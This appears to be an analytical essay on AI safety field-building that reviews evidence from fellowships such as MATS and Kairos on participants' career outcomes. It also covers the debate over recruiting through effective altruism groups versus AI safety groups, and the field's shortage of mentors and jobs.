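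Kairos works with more than 100 organisers a semester, so it could follow up student groups on a larger scale than any single university could, but it has not yet published such results. It found roughly 80 people in full-time roles, but that count covers all its programmes, including SPAR, which expected to accept more than 500 people in its latest round alone. Kairos (2026) calls the count conservative because it includes only organisations that Kairos considers committed to AI safety. Kairos doesn't give the total number of participants, so the count can't be used to calculate a conversion rate for student groups or for its programmes overall.

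Kairos also reports that its most promising participants now start doing useful work within about five to nine months, compared with its earlier estimate of one to three years. For Pathfinder, this refers to perhaps the top 30% of participants, so the typical organiser may take much longer. Kairos thinks the main cause is a stronger sense of urgency, with some people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. If so, follow-ups can measure results sooner than BlueDot's did, but more of the people they find working in the field might have entered it without the programme.

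### Research fellowships and work on AI capabilities

Research fellowships report much higher conversion rates, as expected of programmes that choose people already close to the field. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reviewed 647 profiles from nine fellowships and found about 80% working in AI safety. Clay judged this quickly and without a formal definition, and could include only people who had mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. MATS reports the same share for alumni who graduated before 2025. Such figures can include independent researchers as well as people with jobs. In an earlier MATS survey, which 72 alumni (46%) answered in 2024, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated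 would often have entered the field without the programme. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main aim is to get talented people into the field faster.

Some graduates go on to make AI more capable, which could bring the dangers closer. Only one of the 72 MATS respondents reported doing so, though two more alumni did after the cut-off for the statistics. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. When a reader raised the worry under Bergal's post, a commenter from MATS replied that its alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles by 8 to 1. By that ratio, about 11% of the alumni in these two kinds of role work on capabilities, far more than the survey suggested. The commenter thought the trade well worth making, guessing that one new safety researcher could offset as many as 100 new capabilities researchers. The usual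 reason given is that far fewer people work on safety, so each new researcher matters more. Another commenter objected that some alignment work makes current models more useful without helping to control much smarter ones. If so, a few of the alumni counted as working on safety may belong in the capabilities count.

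## Recruiting through effective altruism or through AI safety directly

EA organisers argued most openly in 2023 about whether to recruit through EA or through AI safety directly. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of EA's largest donors, had collapsed in November 2022 and damaged the movement's reputation. ChatGPT came out the same month, and AI risk soon became a mainstream subject. Some organisers of university EA groups began to wonder whether they should run AI safety groups instead.

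### Five times as many applications

The best-known figures for AI-first outreach come from MIT. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* reports that organisers there put similar effort into advertising EA and AI safety programmes in 2022–23, and received about five times as many applications for the AI safety ones. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. About two dozen students who had excelled in international competitions, such as science olympiads, or had significant research experience took part in the AI safety programmes, while very few took part in the EA ones.

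Jeyapragasan thought the pattern was similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, though probably less extreme. A commenter at Carnegie Mellon also saw a lot of interest in AI safety there, and little overlap between the people who came to AI safety events and those who came to EA events. If that is typical, an AI safety group mostly finds people whom an EA group would have missed. One likely reason is that students can worry about AI without being especially altruistic. Jeyapragasan had the impression that many people already working full time on existential risk from AI were not mainly motivated by concern for all people, including future generations.

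Many applicants never finish a reading group, let alone take a job in the field, so a programme's impact depends on how much it raises their chance of entering the field. Suppose 500 students join the AI safety programmes and 100 join the EA ones. If the AI safety programmes raise each student's chance by 1 percentage point, they add 5 people to the field. The EA programmes would have to raise each student's chance by 5 points to add as many.

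That could happen if more of the AI safety students were already heading for the field. It is still a lot to ask of an EA programme, because many of its members will choose other causes or ordinary careers. If both programmes have the same number of places, the extra applications only let the AI safety organisers be choosier, and the students they choose may be the ones who least need help.

How long recruits stay might also matter. One commenter pointed out that people who join EA often devote much of their lives to it and stay for a long time, and that nobody yet knew whether AI safety groups would produce the same loyalty. Jeyapragasan also wondered whether ethical commitments would sustain a career change better than alarm or amazement at AI.

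### The complaint about EA groups

*University EA Groups Need Fixing* (August 2023), by a student who had recently resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group, gives a different reason to separate the two. It describes an introductory reading group that began with charities and animals, then moved on to existential risk and AI. In a late session, participants could say what they thought, but an inexperienced discussion leader might answer any criticism of EA with a lecture. The author admits to exaggerating, but argues that people who liked the AI sessions tended to stay, while those who preferred global health often concluded that EA had no place for them.

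The author had also done some of the steering. In the last session of one reading group, two participants named AI safety as the most pressing problem, two named global health and one named climate change. The author pushed the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

Some readers found this weak evidence of groupthink, since three of the five had disagreed with the supposed party line. Another asked whether people also need a background in climate science before they can decide that climate change matters most. But someone who had helped restart an EA group elsewhere reported an almost identical experience. Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's work with university groups, replied that CEA was worried about this too. CEA most often turned groups down because their organisers agreed with EA ideas without understanding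 the arguments. MacAskill replied that groups find it easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. MacAskill mainly suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, which would leave EA free to consider other answers.

If many EA groups were steering members towards AI safety in 2020–22, some of their success in Open Philanthropy's surveys came from AI safety recruitment presented as general EA outreach. A group that became more open-minded, as the author wanted, might produce fewer AI safety researchers. But the effect may be small. The author suspected that discussion leaders have less influence than the rest of the post implies, because most people who get deeply involved already held similar views.

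AI-first outreach is more open about its purpose. *AI Safety University Organizing* (2024) reports that nearly all the organisers who voted at a 2024 workshop agreed that AI safety groups should mention catastrophic risks in their advertising. But a newcomer at an AI safety retreat can feel the same pressure to agree with confident people who know more. Jeyapragasan conceded that AI safety groups had put less emphasis on careful reasoning than EA groups had.

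### Reasons to keep EA groups

In *Why EA Community building* (June 2023), Gledhill, who worked on CEA's groups team, defended EA groups. Gledhill was glad to see AI safety groups and wanted them to grow, but thought that some organisers were better suited to EA, and that EA groups would become irrelevant or disappear if all the best organisers chose AI safety. Gledhill also argued that the question of how to do the most good had attracted talented people whom AI safety might not have attracted. If the risks from AI turned out differently from what EAs expected, Gledhill added, the world would still have a network of people who cared about EA ideas.

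As evidence that EA groups work, Gledhill cited the 2020 survey, in which 42% of respondents mentioned local groups. That figure can't show that EA groups work better than AI safety groups, which were rare at the time. The argument that the two kinds of group attract different people is stronger. The small overlap between them at Carnegie Mellon supports it, but is equally a reason to have an AI safety group. One reader, Milena Canzler, disliked the implication that EA groups exist to supply people to AI safety, and asked why a funder with that aim would support general EA groups.

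McCurdy argued in the same month that the early success of AI safety groups might not carry over to others. The successful groups were only about a year old, were at top universities, and had exceptionally able organisers and a great deal of money. An ordinary group might achieve less and cost more for each person it helped. The worry about age now looks less serious, because there were about 70 AI safety groups by 2024 and Chin and Rodskog count MIT's among the field's strongest sources of talent. It is less clear how well groups do without a top university, exceptional organisers or generous funding.

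An older objection was that AI safety is a poor basis for any student community. Around 2022, one university organiser argued that fewer than 1% of a group's members would find jobs in the field, so most of the organisers' effort would be wasted. The organiser suggested recruiting for particular jobs and sending students to shared courses instead. The 1% came from hiring rounds at Anthropic and Redwood Research that had drawn about 100 applicants for each place. But people can apply for many jobs, so the success rate in one hiring round is not the share of group members who eventually find work. Someone who replied to the organiser also blamed vague job advertisements for encouraging unqualified people to apply. The few groups that have reported later results, such as the one at British Columbia, appear to have done better than 1%.

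McCurdy had also warned that one kind of student group tends to crowd out another. EA groups had once displaced groups for 80,000 Hours and for Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. By October 2025, AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) thought this was probably a mistake, at least to the extent it was happening. Claire Zabel, who had recommended in 2022 that outreach put less emphasis on EA, agreed that the shift away from EA had gone too far.

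MacAskill argues, in part, that a typical group member is about 20 and needs some three years to start contributing to AI safety, so a student who joined in 2025 would begin in 2028. That might be too late if very capable AI arrives soon. Other problems, such as the welfare of AI systems or the risk of a few people using AI to seize power, would still need work then, and MacAskill thinks they particularly suit people with an EA outlook. The best students may need less than three years, though, since Chin and Rodskog say it is not uncommon for them to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months.

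MacAskill thought the best counterargument was that AI safety recruitment was booming, and that a university with only an EA group would miss out. MacAskill preferred having both groups where possible, with some shared events. A commenter recalled that the AI safety group at their university had been much more serious and lively than the EA group, which attracted people who wanted to discuss ideas without acting on them. Many students may have had that experience, but it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the subject. If the most energetic organisers move to AI safety, their groups will look better even if the subject itself makes no difference. The same doubt applies to the applications at MIT.

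### What movement leaders thought in 2023

In March 2023, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy set up a working group on whether the movement should recruit more for particular causes and less for EA. Its members, who included Zabel and MacAskill, nearly all favoured some change. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant keeping the current balance and 10 meant moving all outreach to particular causes, most chose between 6 and 8, and one chose 3. Open Philanthropy's longtermist team was already shifting its spending towards particular causes.

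A larger survey followed in August, before the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people who help run the EA movement. Of the 45 invitees, 41 answered. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 |
| Most EA outreach should include discussion of AI safety | 5.6 |
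| Most AI safety outreach should not present or assume EA ideas | 5.4 |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups | 5.4 |
| Some EA principles should be a core part of the AI safety field | 4.6 |
| EAs should promote AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas | 4.5 |

The leaders mostly wanted separate AI safety groups, but were split on whether the field should adopt EA principles. They also wanted EA groups to keep talking about AI.

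The response rate was high, but the organisers had chosen the invitees, and the answers are opinions about what would work. Jeyapragasan and Gledhill were both on the invitation list, so the averages partly reflect the same arguments. Not everyone had reached their views independently, either. In a separate anonymous survey, 23 of the invitees rated how far their organisation deferred to Open Philanthropy in setting its priorities, and the average was 4.4 out of 7.

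Justen, Base and Li, who worked at CEA, sent a similar survey to 54 AI safety experts that year, and 19 replied. Most also wanted separate groups at the top 20 universities but were unsure about the top 100, so Chin and Rodskog's 2026 campaign goes further than these experts clearly endorsed. Most of the experts also thought that engaging with EA improved people's AI safety work. Justen and colleagues warn against putting much weight on this finding, because CEA was less likely to know experts who thought the opposite.

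### How the routes have changed

Bergal's remark that direct entry into AI safety has become more common is a funder's impression, and Coefficient Giving has not published figures to support it. The remark is probably right, because many AI safety groups have appeared and people hear about AI much more often. But the trend doesn't show that AI-first outreach works better, because as AI safety groups replace EA groups, more people will come in directly even if the new groups are no better at recruiting.

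Chin and Rodskog use the high rank of university groups in the 2023 survey to argue for AI safety groups. McCurdy's talk *Rekindling the Fire* argues for EA groups, citing the same result from an unreleased Open Philanthropy survey, which is probably the same survey. The 25% figure can't be used to favour one kind of group over the other because it covers both, though Coefficient Giving may be able to separate them using the original answers.

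The two routes are also hard to separate. BlueDot's early alignment course began at EA Cambridge, and around 2022 *AI safety university groups* advised busy organisers elsewhere to advertise a virtual version of it. Many AI safety groups began inside EA groups, though by 2024 their organisers often wanted some distance from EA. At the workshop that year, they voted 9 to 3.5, with some half-votes, against the idea that joint socials with the campus EA club were fine.

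EA still helps to create AI safety groups. In *Help (re)start AI safety at UPenn* (August 2026), Hazem thanked people at EA conferences for encouraging the attempt to revive a group at the University of Pennsylvania. Hazem had also tried and failed to find students to start EA groups at four nearby colleges. A student who discovers the field through the Penn group will seem to have entered it directly, even though EA conferences helped to revive the group. If a funder stopped paying for those conferences because newcomers no longer seemed to need them, it might lose some of the people who start AI safety groups.

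### Too few mentors and jobs

More entrants are useful only if the field has work for them. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many organisations could not take on more junior researchers because they had too few senior people to supervise them. Money alone doesn't solve this, since each senior researcher can mentor only so many people well. Organisations therefore looked for recruits who needed little supervision. AI was making experience even more valuable, because experienced engineers were much better than juniors at spotting bad code written by AI. Interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years.

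The number of people trying to enter the field has grown quickly. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet projects that they will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. That is more than the field's entire full-time workforce in 2025, which 80,000 Hours estimated at a little over a thousand, although some people may do more than one fellowship.

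This reduces the value of an extra junior researcher by either route. If an organisation can supervise only two new researchers, a third good applicant does not increase the number it hires. The applicant may be slightly better than the person they displace, or may have to look elsewhere. Some look to capabilities teams at AI companies. Commenters on Jeyapragasan's post in 2023 knew people who had completed AI safety programmes, failed to find or take safety jobs, and gone to work on capabilities.

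However, the number of jobs can grow. MATS reports that 10% of its earlier alumni founded AI safety organisations, which can employ others. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected Anthropic's staff to donate much more to the field, which would make capable people scarcer relative to money. A student group that produces one good founder could be worth more than one that produces several people competing for the same fellowship.

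The field is also short of organisers who can train others, senior operations staff, and people who understand both policy and technology. EA groups might help, because they attract students from outside computer science. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, whose author moved from EA community building into AI safety, calls that move "long and bumpy". Generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. AI safety groups have organisers who could fill some of these posts, but most of them want to be researchers. The experts surveyed in 2023 were already asking for experienced mentors, whom neither kind of student group can supply quickly.
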